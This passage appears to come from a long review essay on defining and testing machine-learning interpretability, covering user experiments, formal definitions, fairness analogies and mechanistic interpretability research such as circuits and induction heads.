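| What participants had to do | Result in the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | Easiest when they saw the weights of the two-feature model |
| Follow the model on ordinary apartments | No significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model |
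| Correct the model on the three-bathroom apartment | Worse when they saw the weights |

Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. But their estimates were no closer to its predictions, and the difference in confidence didn't reappear in the second experiment, which used lower prices. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

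People who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its errors in the first, second and fourth experiments, but not in the third, where people estimated every price before they had heard of the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual. Among those who got the warning, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

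These results don't mean that doctors would be better off without the pneumonia card. The participants were lay people, the researchers tested only linear models on one task, and some participants may have distrusted a model that ignored six of the features they could see. The researchers also used the visible weights to find the model's weakness and design the trap. Visible weights can help someone who has time to look for faults, though they can distract someone who is estimating one price after another.

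Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that researchers can't measure interpretability directly, but can vary a model's size or presentation and measure what people are then able to do. Their results also show why researchers can't assume that findings at one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's levels of evaluation will hold at another. A researcher who tested only forward simulation would have chosen the small model with visible internals, although it made people worse at noticing a serious error.

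### Cards that state what an explanation means

Even a correct explanation can lead people to the wrong conclusion. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old woman who is refused a loan. The bank tells her she would get one if she had $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She might assume that $20,000 would also be enough, and that it won't matter if she is 34 by the time she has saved the money. Both assumptions may be false if the model is complicated, even though the bank's statement is true.

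They propose that whoever supplies an explanation should add a card listing the conclusions that are safe to draw from it. They built one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 marks. According to the card, this advice stays valid for any larger amount as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a change in other facts, such as the applicant's job, could alter the decision.

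Cards for SHAP are harder to write. In one example, SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, which suggests that the model would predict a higher risk of heart disease if the patient were older. But the prediction falls when only the patient's age increases, because the SHAP values of the other features change too. The card adds a band showing how much the prediction could change as age varies. If the band is very wide, a doctor knows not to use the plot to judge how age would change the prediction.

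A card turns a vague explanation into statements that someone can check, though it doesn't define interpretability. Günther and colleagues also prove that, in a precise mathematical sense, explanations like the bank's carry no reliable information about the model's behaviour unless they come with a region in which the advice stays valid.

Developers would have to design a card for each method and use. More importantly, Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people misread explanations less often with a card. The apartment experiments are a reason for caution, because extra information about a model distracted some of the people it was supposed to help.

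### Was the missing definition to blame?

Doshi-Velez and Kim's best evidence that the missing definition held back evaluation comes from research on fairness and privacy, where rigorous work flourished after researchers wrote down formal criteria. Moshkovitz and colleagues compare explainability with deep learning, where successful methods also came before theory. Deep learning researchers could tell that their methods worked because predictions improved on shared tests, but explainability has no comparable signal of progress.

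Fairness has several competing formal criteria, so the comparison suggests that having precise criteria probably helped more than agreeing on one. Precision alone isn't enough, though, since SHAP has an exact formula and people still disagree about when its values are the right ones to use.

Evaluation also improved while the definition was still missing. Quantitative tests became more common between 2016 and 2020, and researchers ran the randomization checks and the apartment experiments without first settling on a definition of interpretability. In each case they chose a purpose and tested whether a method served it.

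Cost is a better explanation for the shortage of studies with people, but it applies mainly to studies with experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention the time, money and ethics approval that studies with people require. The basic payments to participants in all four apartment experiments totaled about $7,300, not counting the recruitment platform's fees or the researchers' time. Many machine-learning laboratories could afford that.

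For studies with lay people, habits and incentives probably matter more than the missing definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, although researchers there have no agreed definition of interpretability either. In 2017, Lipton blamed academic incentives, because careers depended on technical work and machine-learning conferences seldom published papers that questioned the foundations of a field. Conferences have since become more open to such papers, and *Position* itself appeared at one of the leading ones, but most papers still propose a new method.

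Some of the difficulty of evaluation would remain even with a definition and better incentives. Krishna and colleagues note that researchers can check an attribution directly only if they know which features matter to the model, and for a complicated black box they usually don't. They can instead delete features, retrain the model or randomize its weights, but each test measures something different, and a method may pass one and fail another.

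The missing definition accounts best for researchers' trouble comparing results. A team can show that its method passes its own test, but another team's test may measure a different property, in which case nobody can say which method is better. The missing definition accounts less well for how rarely researchers test explanations on people.

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, doubt that a general definition is necessary or even possible. They suggest that developers ask the users in each application what kind of explanation they need, then try to build a method that supplies it or show that no method can. A chemist, for example, might want to know which part of a molecule led a network to its classification. Researchers could then compare methods by how well they find that part.

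Naik and Turán's approach would give each application its own test, but it depends on users being able to say what they want. They expect it to work in forensic, medical and scientific settings, where people already have a rough idea of what counts as an explanation. They admit that it postpones part of the problem by leaving it to the user.

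## Can interpretability be defined so that it can be tested?

Naik and Turán would let the users in each application decide what to test. Other researchers have looked for one definition that can be used to test any model. The earliest attempt came almost three decades before Lipton's critique.

### Teaching people what a machine has learned

In 1988, the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) summarise them in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*:

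- Weak: the program predicts more accurately as it gets more data.
- Strong: it also writes down what it has learned in symbols, for example as rules.
- Ultra-strong: it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than people who studied only the training data.

A neural network that improves with data meets the weak criterion, and the pneumonia card would meet the strong one if software had learned it. Nobody can tell from reading either model whether it meets the ultra-strong criterion, because that depends on how people perform after reading it.

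Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that the idea faded because accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. Definitions of machine learning from the 1990s therefore tended to keep only accuracy. In their view, this ended up favouring statistical methods over ones that learn symbolic rules.

They supplied the missing measure, which is the mean accuracy with which people from a given population classify new cases after studying a program briefly and without looking at it again. This is the program's comprehensibility for that population. The new cases are a random sample of those the program covers. Suppose ten doctors read the pneumonia card and its cutoff of 3 points, put it away, and each decide whether to admit 20 invented patients. If 180 of their 200 decisions match the card's, its comprehensibility for doctors like them is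 about 0.9.

This is stricter than Lipton's simulatability, which lets a person keep the model in view while working through it. Someone could follow a ten-page list of rules line by line and still remember too little of it to classify anything without looking at it.

In slides about the research, Muggleton and colleagues describe the participants as 43 cognitive science students with a good background in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. One example question uses a relation called *p*, which holds between two people if *p1* links the first to a third person and the third to the second. *p1* means "father or mother of". The task is to decide whether *p* holds between John and Harry if John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. It does, because *p* means "grandparent", though you can't tell that from the name.

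Students did better when they recognised what a relation meant, and those who took longer to read a program tended to understand it less. The results only partly confirmed that longer programs are harder to understand. Programs with meaningless names were also harder to understand, a difference that complexity rankings do not account for.

Another experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion itself. It used a relation called *exo*, which held between two items if two steps, each of either of two kinds, led from one to the other. This has the same logical form as "grandparent", but the setting was chemistry and the names were uninformative. People who saw only examples could not learn the relation. They could apply it correctly once they had the definition produced by a learning program, Metagol. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy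 to understand once stated.

The experiment was a real test because it could have failed, but its setting was easy in one respect. Metagol's definition was exactly right, so learning it meant getting better at the task. Learning the pneumonia card could make doctors worse. If they reproduced its decisions perfectly, its comprehensibility would be 1, but they would send home asthmatic patients whom they would otherwise have admitted, so the card would fail Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

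### Explanations that make people worse

When researchers measure how much an explanation helps, the result can be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who received it minus the accuracy of people who learned from examples alone. The explanation is harmful if the difference is negative.

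The researchers first tried to teach people noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. The adults already played well, and the explanations overwhelmed the younger pupils. So they disguised it as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming one of nine territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible wins correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

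A program learned a winning strategy, and the researchers turned its rules into explanations made of text and pictures. Participants took a 15-question test, practised on nine positions with the correct moves shown, and then took a second test. Half of them also saw the explanations during practice. The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online who scored close to average on the first test, 29 in each group. In the table, a threat means holding two of the three places needed to win while the last is free.

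| Position | What the explained rule tells the player to do | Result of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Can win in one move | Make the winning move | No significant difference |
| Can win in two moves | Make two threats at once and leave the opponent none | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Can win in three moves | Make one threat, so that after the opponent blocks it you can make two | Worse (p = 0.005) |

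Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". A rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and saves effort compared with solving the problem directly. The rule for one-move wins saves no effort. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses when written out in full, but participants' descriptions of their strategies suggested they could manage only about two.

The window is plausible, but the researchers used the same experiment to estimate its two-clause limit and to confirm it. They also counted the lack of a significant benefit for one-move wins as confirmation, although a study with few participants can easily miss a small benefit. The harm on three-move wins is harder to dismiss. The explanation there was correct and used plain words and pictures, so someone judging it by its form would probably have called the strategy interpretable.

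Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, asked whether language models could write such explanations. They wanted to teach the skill of choosing the most informative test. In an electrical circuit with one faulty gate, for example, a good first test rules out about half of the gates whatever its result. A program learned the strategy as logical rules, some language models described the rules in English, and others turned the descriptions into an explanation.

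Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned by themselves, 62 received the language models' explanations and 42 received short explanations by experts. Participants then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task.

The researchers had also asked language models to rate explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The ratings were a poor guide to learning. The models rated explanations written by language models above hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier studies. For one of the teaching tasks, they gave high scores to explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit, a critical error that the researchers found by reading the explanations.

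In an exploratory follow-up analysis, the experts' short explanations did help participants who had started well, but only in some comparisons. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and newer models might give different results. A repeat would still need human participants, because the judges' ratings couldn't replace them.

### Two routes to the same answer

A teaching experiment can show that an explanation failed, but it gives a developer little help in building a better model. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, wanted a definition that does both. Theirs compares two routes from an input to an answer in the user's own terms:

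1. Run the model on the input, then translate its output.
2. Translate the input, then let the user work out the answer.

The model is interpretable to that user if the two routes agree for every possible input. With *m* for the model, *h* for the user's reasoning and τ for the translation, the condition is

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance. Their example is a model whose workings the user doesn't know, with two yes-or-no inputs, X1 and X2. Suppose every object is a 0 or a 1, and the user translates X1 as "is a one", X2 as "is red" and the output as "is even". Their table of the model's behaviour lists three of the four input combinations, and the table below adds the fourth.

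| Input (X1, X2) | Model's output | Route 1: output translated | Input translated | Route 2: user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | Even | A red 0 | Even |
| (0, 0) | 1 | Even | A 0 that isn't red | Even |
| (1, 0) | 0 | Odd | A 1 that isn't red | Odd |
| (1, 1) | Not given | Unknown | A red 1 | Odd |

The routes agree on all three rows of the original table, but the definition requires them to agree on every input. A model that returns 0 for every 1 would fit those rows, and so would a model that does the same except when the 1 is red. The user understands the first model completely but is wrong about the second whenever a red 1 appears. Barbiero and colleagues would call the second model partially interpretable, since they treat interpretability as a matter of degree.

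This definition makes interpretability relative to a user, and it oddly implies that every function is interpretable in principle, because somebody only needs to find a translation and a way of reasoning that make the routes agree.

### Why correct prediction isn't enough

A model can meet this definition even for someone who is wrong about how it works. The hospital's 11-parameter network makes the same decisions as the pneumonia card, so a doctor who knows the card by heart can predict every one of them, and by the definition the network is interpretable to that doctor. But the doctor would be wrong about how the network reaches those decisions, because asthma can take far more points off a patient's score in the network than on the card.

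In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues accept that being able to predict a model is "essential (but not enough)". They add three conditions, each addressing a problem with the original definition.

Checking every input is usually impossible. There are 2^100 possible 10-by-10 black-and-white images, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a complete table needs an entry for each. The information invariance condition therefore requires a much smaller set of variables that keeps everything in the input relevant to the output. If a model's decision depends only on three yes-or-no facts about the image, a table with eight rows is enough.

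This makes the last step of the calculation checkable, but someone still has to find out whether the network extracts the three facts correctly from 1.3 × 10^30 possible images. But a complete table is needed only for certainty. If a doctor correctly predicts a model's decisions on all 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that the doctor would be right about at least 99% of such cases. The remaining cases, up to 1%, could still be the patients for whom the model's decisions are strangest.

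A translation can make the routes agree and still mislead. In an example from the 2025 paper, a model has internal variables labelled *nulla* (Latin for zero) and *unum* (one), but it switches *unum* on when it sees a 0. If the translation turns *unum* into "zero" and *nulla* into "one", the two mistakes cancel and the user predicts perfectly, but anyone who reads the labels gets the model backwards. The added condition, **concept-closure invariance**, requires a word in the model's vocabulary and its translation to apply to the same objects, so "black" may become *noir* but not *un*. Developers can't detect the swap from the predictions alone, so they would also need to check the model's labels against examples that people have labelled.

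The zeros that stood for normal heart rates in the pneumonia records could mislead a doctor in a similar way, since a doctor would read "heart rate 0" as "the heart has stopped".

**Structural invariance.** The model must also belong to a class of functions that the user can reason about. The 2026 paper gives the example of a model that responds when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In a simplified version, its score is x1 + x2 − 2 × x1 × x2, so it gives 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). A student who thinks only in weighted sums can match the first three scores with x1 + x2, but that gives 2 for (1, 1). A researcher who can also reason about functions with a bend gets all four right by subtracting 2 × max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which is zero except at (1, 1). The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

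Barbiero and colleagues hypothesise that the four conditions together are sufficient. They treat properties such as sparsity and monotonicity as ways of meeting one or another of these conditions. Sparsity reduces the information a user has to check, while monotonicity, such as a rule that risk must rise with age, matters only if users expect it. Even a short decision tree would fail if it split on single pixels, because a pixel isn't a concept that anyone uses to recognise a cat.

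### From conditions to measurements

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turned a revised set of conditions into computable measures. They assume a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and start from three premises about what makes a model interpretable to that user. Each premise leads to a measure that is zero when the model satisfies that premise.

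For shared concepts, the measure is whether the model orders things as the user does. The researchers made copies of a picture of a digit with increasing amounts of red and tested whether three vision-language models, which handle both images and text, ranked them correctly. All three often made mistakes, and two sometimes changed their answer when the same pair of pictures appeared in the opposite order. The researchers fixed the ranking for one of those two without retraining it, by comparing each picture with a set of correctly ordered examples.

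Another measure tests whether a model's output depends only on the concepts. It runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the output depends more on other information. When the researchers treated the chain of thought of the language model Qwen2.5 as its concepts, the score was above 0.8, so the model's next word depended largely on information that the written reasoning did not capture. Steerling-8B, a language model built around roughly 33,000 labelled concepts, did much better. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of them, though that is still far more than a person can follow.

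The last measure checks the form of the function, such as whether it is linear. A function of one concept is linear if its value at any point equals the average of its values at equal distances on either side. The function c² is 9 at c = 3, but the average of its values at 2 and 4 is 10, so a user who assumed it was linear would be off by 1.

These measures answer the complaint that nobody can test a definition of interpretability. They do less to support the paper's larger claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. One of the small language models that the researchers trained predicted from concepts alone, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model of similar size. The researchers closed most of the gap by adding a second component that can use information outside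 the concepts. In some designs, anyone can switch this component off and recover the interpretable part unchanged, but doing so loses most of the accuracy. Leaving it on makes the output depend on more than the shared concepts, which contradicts the paper's own premise.

### Whose reasoning, and whose concepts?

All these definitions need a description of the user. The 2026 paper on four conditions describes people by the kinds of function they can reason about, such as linear ones. It takes this information as given and offers no way to find it out for a particular doctor.

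This is a serious gap, because people don't stick to one kind of function. The student who thinks in weighted sums could learn the rule "exactly one of the two" in a few seconds, or memorise four rows. The student would then predict the model perfectly, although the definition classifies the model as uninterpretable to that student. Muggleton and colleagues' measure avoids the problem by testing real people and counting their mistakes. A developer could use the formal conditions to design a model based on assumptions about its users, and use such a test to check those assumptions.

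In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) regard the formal conditions as useful alongside their own approach, but say that the framework doesn't spell out how breaking a condition leads to a concrete failure in existing interpretability methods. The swapped labels and the heart rate of zero show how this can happen for shared concepts. It is less clear for the form of the function. If a risk model has a slight curve where the doctor imagines a straight line, the measure will be above zero, but the hospital can't tell from that whether any patient will come to harm.

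They also warn of a "streetlight effect", named after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. If researchers accept only concepts that people already have, they may overlook structure that strongly affects what a model does. Joshi and colleagues mention evidence that concepts from inside a model can improve the play of chess grandmasters. Before the grandmasters learned those concepts, a model that relied on them would have failed the shared-concepts condition.

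A defender could reply that the condition is relative to the user, so the model became more interpretable to the grandmasters as they learned. That reply is consistent, but the condition would not have prompted anyone to look for the new concepts. Michie's ultra-strong criterion fits this case better because a machine meets it by teaching people something they didn't know.

### One definition or many?

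Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition of interpretability can exist, because what counts as interpretable depends on the subject area. Murphy made a stronger claim in 2023, quoted by Barbiero and colleagues, that there is no universal mathematical definition and never will be. Barbiero and colleagues reply that without one, researchers have long lists of desirable properties and no way to connect them. They argue that a definition can be universal in form while leaving the user to be specified.

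The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Like Rudin's recipe, *The Standard Interpretable Model* minimises error plus a penalty for each broken condition. But it derives the penalties from premises about the user rather than from experts in each subject, so different premises give different penalties. Barbiero and colleagues compare this to geometry, where different postulates produce different but consistent theories. Rudin could accept all of this and still object that a formula isn't a definition if its most important part is left unspecified.

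The remaining disagreement is about whether the same few conditions matter everywhere. The formalisers could be shown wrong if somebody found a property that people need to understand a model and that doesn't follow from the conditions. But they say they would consider adding a condition for any such property, which makes it hard to tell when that has happened. They acknowledge, for instance, that researchers have no agreed way to formalise simplicity. Their list went from one condition in 2025 to four and then to three premises in 2026. Such changes are normal for a young theory, but they give Rudin's side little reason to concede.

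Kovalerchuk and colleagues reject the claim in Christoph Molnar's textbook that interpretability has no mathematical definition, and cite Muggleton and colleagues' measure as one of several that exist. But researchers have to run an experiment to get a number from that measure, and the number applies only to a particular population. The measure shows that interpretability can be tested precisely, but not that it has only one meaning.

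### What happened with fairness and privacy

People who want a formal definition often point to fairness and privacy, as Doshi-Velez and Kim did. The two cases turned out differently.

Differential privacy, a definition of privacy introduced in 2006, became a standard tool. It limits how much adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result. A developer can prove that a program meets this limit without asking people whether they feel their privacy is protected.

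Fairness has many definitions, and some can't be satisfied at the same time. In a made-up example, a court uses software to flag people likely to reoffend, and two groups of 100 people reoffend at different rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Others flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
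| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The software catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a flag means the same risk in both. Yet someone in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone like that in the other group. If the developers equalise the false alarm rates in that last row, one of the other two equalities must fail. No software that raises false alarms can avoid this conflict when the groups reoffend at different rates. The same conflict arose over COMPAS, when ProPublica objected to unequal false alarms and the company behind the tool answered that its scores meant the same thing for both groups.

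Researchers could prove the conflict only because each side had defined fairness as a formula. The proof did not settle which formula the court should choose, but it showed that the formulas could not all be satisfied. Definitions of interpretability may conflict in the same way. In the apartment experiments, one design made a model easier to predict and another made its mistakes easier to catch, though nobody has proved that such a conflict is unavoidable.

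The analogy breaks down because testing interpretability requires information about people. An auditor can check the table above with records of flags and outcomes, and can check differential privacy with a description of the program. To check whether a model is interpretable to doctors, the auditor also needs to know something about doctors, and at present the only reliable way to learn it is to give them cases and see what they get wrong.

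## Did mechanistic interpretability settle the meaning?

Formal definitions of interpretability have to describe the person who is supposed to understand the model. Mechanistic interpretability instead starts from the neural network and studies what its internal parts compute. Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of articles about image classifiers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency maps. Saliency maps were the dominant explanation method for images at the time, but studies such as Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests had made researchers doubt them.

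### Turning a network back into a program

Software translates a programmer's source code into a binary, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. A reverse engineer works back from the binary to something like the source code. Olah proposed doing the same with a network's weights. The approach assumes that networks learn algorithms people could understand, although nothing in training makes those algorithms easy to read. An introductory talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls this the core hypothesis of the field.

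Olah's team tried mechanistic interpretability on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Kästner and Crook (2024) describe the work in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. The team generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, sorted the neurons into families, and found some that seemed to respond to curves. They followed the weights back to the input and saw simple line detectors feeding into detectors for longer lines and early curves, which fed into the curve detectors. To check whether the neurons were responding only to a few particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves, and they responded whatever the colour or fill. One researcher then built a replacement for the curve detectors, setting its weights by hand from the team's account, and it responded to images much as the original did. The original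 used about 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Researchers call a part of a network that does one job like this a circuit.

The best-known example in language models is the induction head, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. These models contain many attention components, called heads, each of which draws information from selected earlier parts of the text. Given "ABABA", a model can predict "B" in two steps. One head adds to each letter a record of the letter before it, so each B carries the information "comes after A". At the final A, the induction head picks out the letters with that record, which are the Bs, and raises the score of B as the next letter. This reverse-engineered account explains how the model uses the earlier letters, whereas a saliency map could at most show that they mattered. It also implies that the same heads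 should complete "QXQXQ" with "X".

### Four meanings in four years

By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- In the narrow technical sense, it is research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a network's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever one particular community of researchers produces.
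- In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models.

The table applies these senses to four pieces of work. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether some property, such as a word's part of speech, can be predicted from a network's internal activity.

| Work | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
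|---|---|---|---|---|
| The induction head | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A probe by linguists outside the community | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A study of inputs and outputs by members of the community | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | No | No | No | Yes |

The technical meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" widened first. Researchers had defined it as reverse engineering a network by examining its weights and activations (the values its neurons take on a given input). Reverse engineering requires looking inside the network, and soon people applied the term to any work that did so. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this drift may have been inevitable.

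They find the cultural meanings harder to justify. In 2021, Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned from images to language. Researchers in natural language processing had already spent years studying language models through attention, single neurons and probes, and had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers often came from outside the field, drawn by arguments that language models might threaten humanity's survival, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. Each group missed much of the other's work, and the older group complained that the newcomers kept reinventing its methods.

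Since the two groups used similar methods, it became hard to say what made one of them mechanistic. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer group, wrote in a popular 2022 guide that the work "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. The newer group later came to accept gradient-based attribution, the idea behind many saliency maps, so the contrast that had prompted the name was gone too. Meanwhile it attracted students and grant money, and many researchers in the older group adopted its label.

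Later definitions differ on where mechanistic interpretability belongs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms people can understand, and classes it as a post-hoc method. Other researchers treat it as a third category beside interpretable models and post-hoc explanation. Lipton's terms can accommodate both views, because the work is post-hoc in its timing but aims at what he called transparency.

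### How much of the network must an explanation cover?

Some researchers want a stricter technical sense, in which a mechanistic explanation traces the complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field, including the induction head, the field's standard example of a mechanism. To meet this standard, an account of the induction head would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier letters to predicting "B". It seems more sensible to call the induction head an explanation of one step, and to ask anyone who cites it how many of the other steps they can explain.

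Kästner and Crook also want more than an account of the parts, but they criticise a different approach, which they call the divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers following it develop separate methods, such as LIME, for different audiences and situations. Each method may answer its own question well, but the combined answers don't show how the network's components work together, so nobody can use them to predict what the network will do in a new situation.

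Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with the text that accompanied them online. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method could highlight the label, but that wouldn't explain why the label affected CLIP's answer more than the fruit did. Researchers studying the network's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knew about those neurons could have predicted the mistake.

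Kästner and Crook want "holistic" explanations, which they distinguish from global ones. A partial dependence curve, for example, is global but doesn't show how the model is organised internally. To get holistic explanations, they recommend mechanistic interpretability, by which they mean a coordinated scientific investigation, like biologists' study of an organism, rather than any particular technique.

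Kästner and Crook make a strong argument against collecting separate explanations, but their main example of success, the curve circuit, doesn't meet their own standard. It explains one function in the early layers of a network that recognises a thousand kinds of object. They call it a proof of principle, which is fair, but it leaves open whether anyone can do the same for a whole network. They also add to the confusion over the word "mechanistic" by applying it to representation engineering, which its inventors presented as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability.

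### A definition with four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to fix the boundary by the kind of explanation researchers seek. In their definition, an explanation of a neural network is mechanistic if it meets four conditions:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to the next piece of text. It doesn't explain the larger system that picks the words, calls tools or runs several models together. This excludes reading a chain of thought.
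- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, and not just to ideas that help people predict it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude a theory of why some networks suddenly stop memorising and start to generalise, because it relies on a hypothetical measure of how "efficient" each circuit is.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "Metal expands when heated" is a law, whereas a mechanistic explanation says that the atoms vibrate more and move apart. This excludes concept-based work, which describes a model in terms of human concepts without tracing how it computes its output.
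- **Falsifiable.** Somebody could show it to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi name the last condition, falsifiability, but say little about it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle disprove it. The paper cites an earlier critique of attention heatmaps and pictures of what neurons respond to, which often help researchers build intuitions without committing them to anything testable. The claim "This head copies the letter after the previous A" is falsifiable, because researchers can switch the head off and see whether the prediction changes.

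The definition is much more precise than "any study of internals", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the work it excludes may be just as valuable. But two of its conditions bring back old problems. They admit that people could also study whole systems causally and mechanistically, and that the restriction to models reflects how the field happened to develop. So the technical definition still partly depends on a community's habits, though it was meant to replace a definition based on them. And if "without gaps" applies to a model's whole behaviour, the induction head again fails to qualify.

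### Matching the claim to the evidence

A causal definition is useful only if researchers have causal evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi and colleagues, sorts the evidence with a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each rung corresponds to a different kind of question, and evidence from a lower rung can't support a claim on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

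| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations in some layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be read off that layer | The layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
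| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked for that prompt | It would work for any other prompt |

Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often describe evidence from one rung as if it came from a higher one. A common example is the sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often call these components the model's concepts, but training only ensures that they reconstruct the activations well. Another program can describe each component and use the description to predict when the component will be active. Such predictions still show only an association, and the descriptions can score highly even on random structure.

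Researchers can reach the third rung with a neural network because they can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is still hard to say what the change means. If overwriting some activations makes the model refuse, researchers don't know whether it would have refused had it recognised the request as harmful, because the new values may have disrupted something else.

Even a proper intervention can mislead researchers about what a component does. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27% and had a similar effect on new questions, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standards, the selected neurons looked like a circuit for capitals. But when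 Yavuz gave them the values they had taken on other capital questions, the answers hardly changed. The neurons' activity was nearly the same whatever the question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular country. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model relied on for all the questions.

### Many mechanisms for one network

Researchers who have causal evidence and interpret it carefully may still find several explanations that pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to answer "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

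"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" removed every possible combination of neurons and connections from a small neural network and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. It then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. A neuron that adds the two inputs, for example, has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if anything above 0 counts as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. A reading was valid only if the gates fitted together through the whole circuit. Each circuit had about 536 valid readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

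They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms that solve the task and looking for parts of the network that, when altered, behaved like the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. In further experiments, the number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

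Lee and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem. If all the doctors in a dataset are men, a neuron that responds to them might represent "doctor" or "male". Testing the neuron on sentences about female doctors would show which. By contrast, Méloux and colleagues' network has only four possible combinations of yes-or-no inputs, and all the surviving circuits get all four right, so there are no other inputs that could distinguish them.

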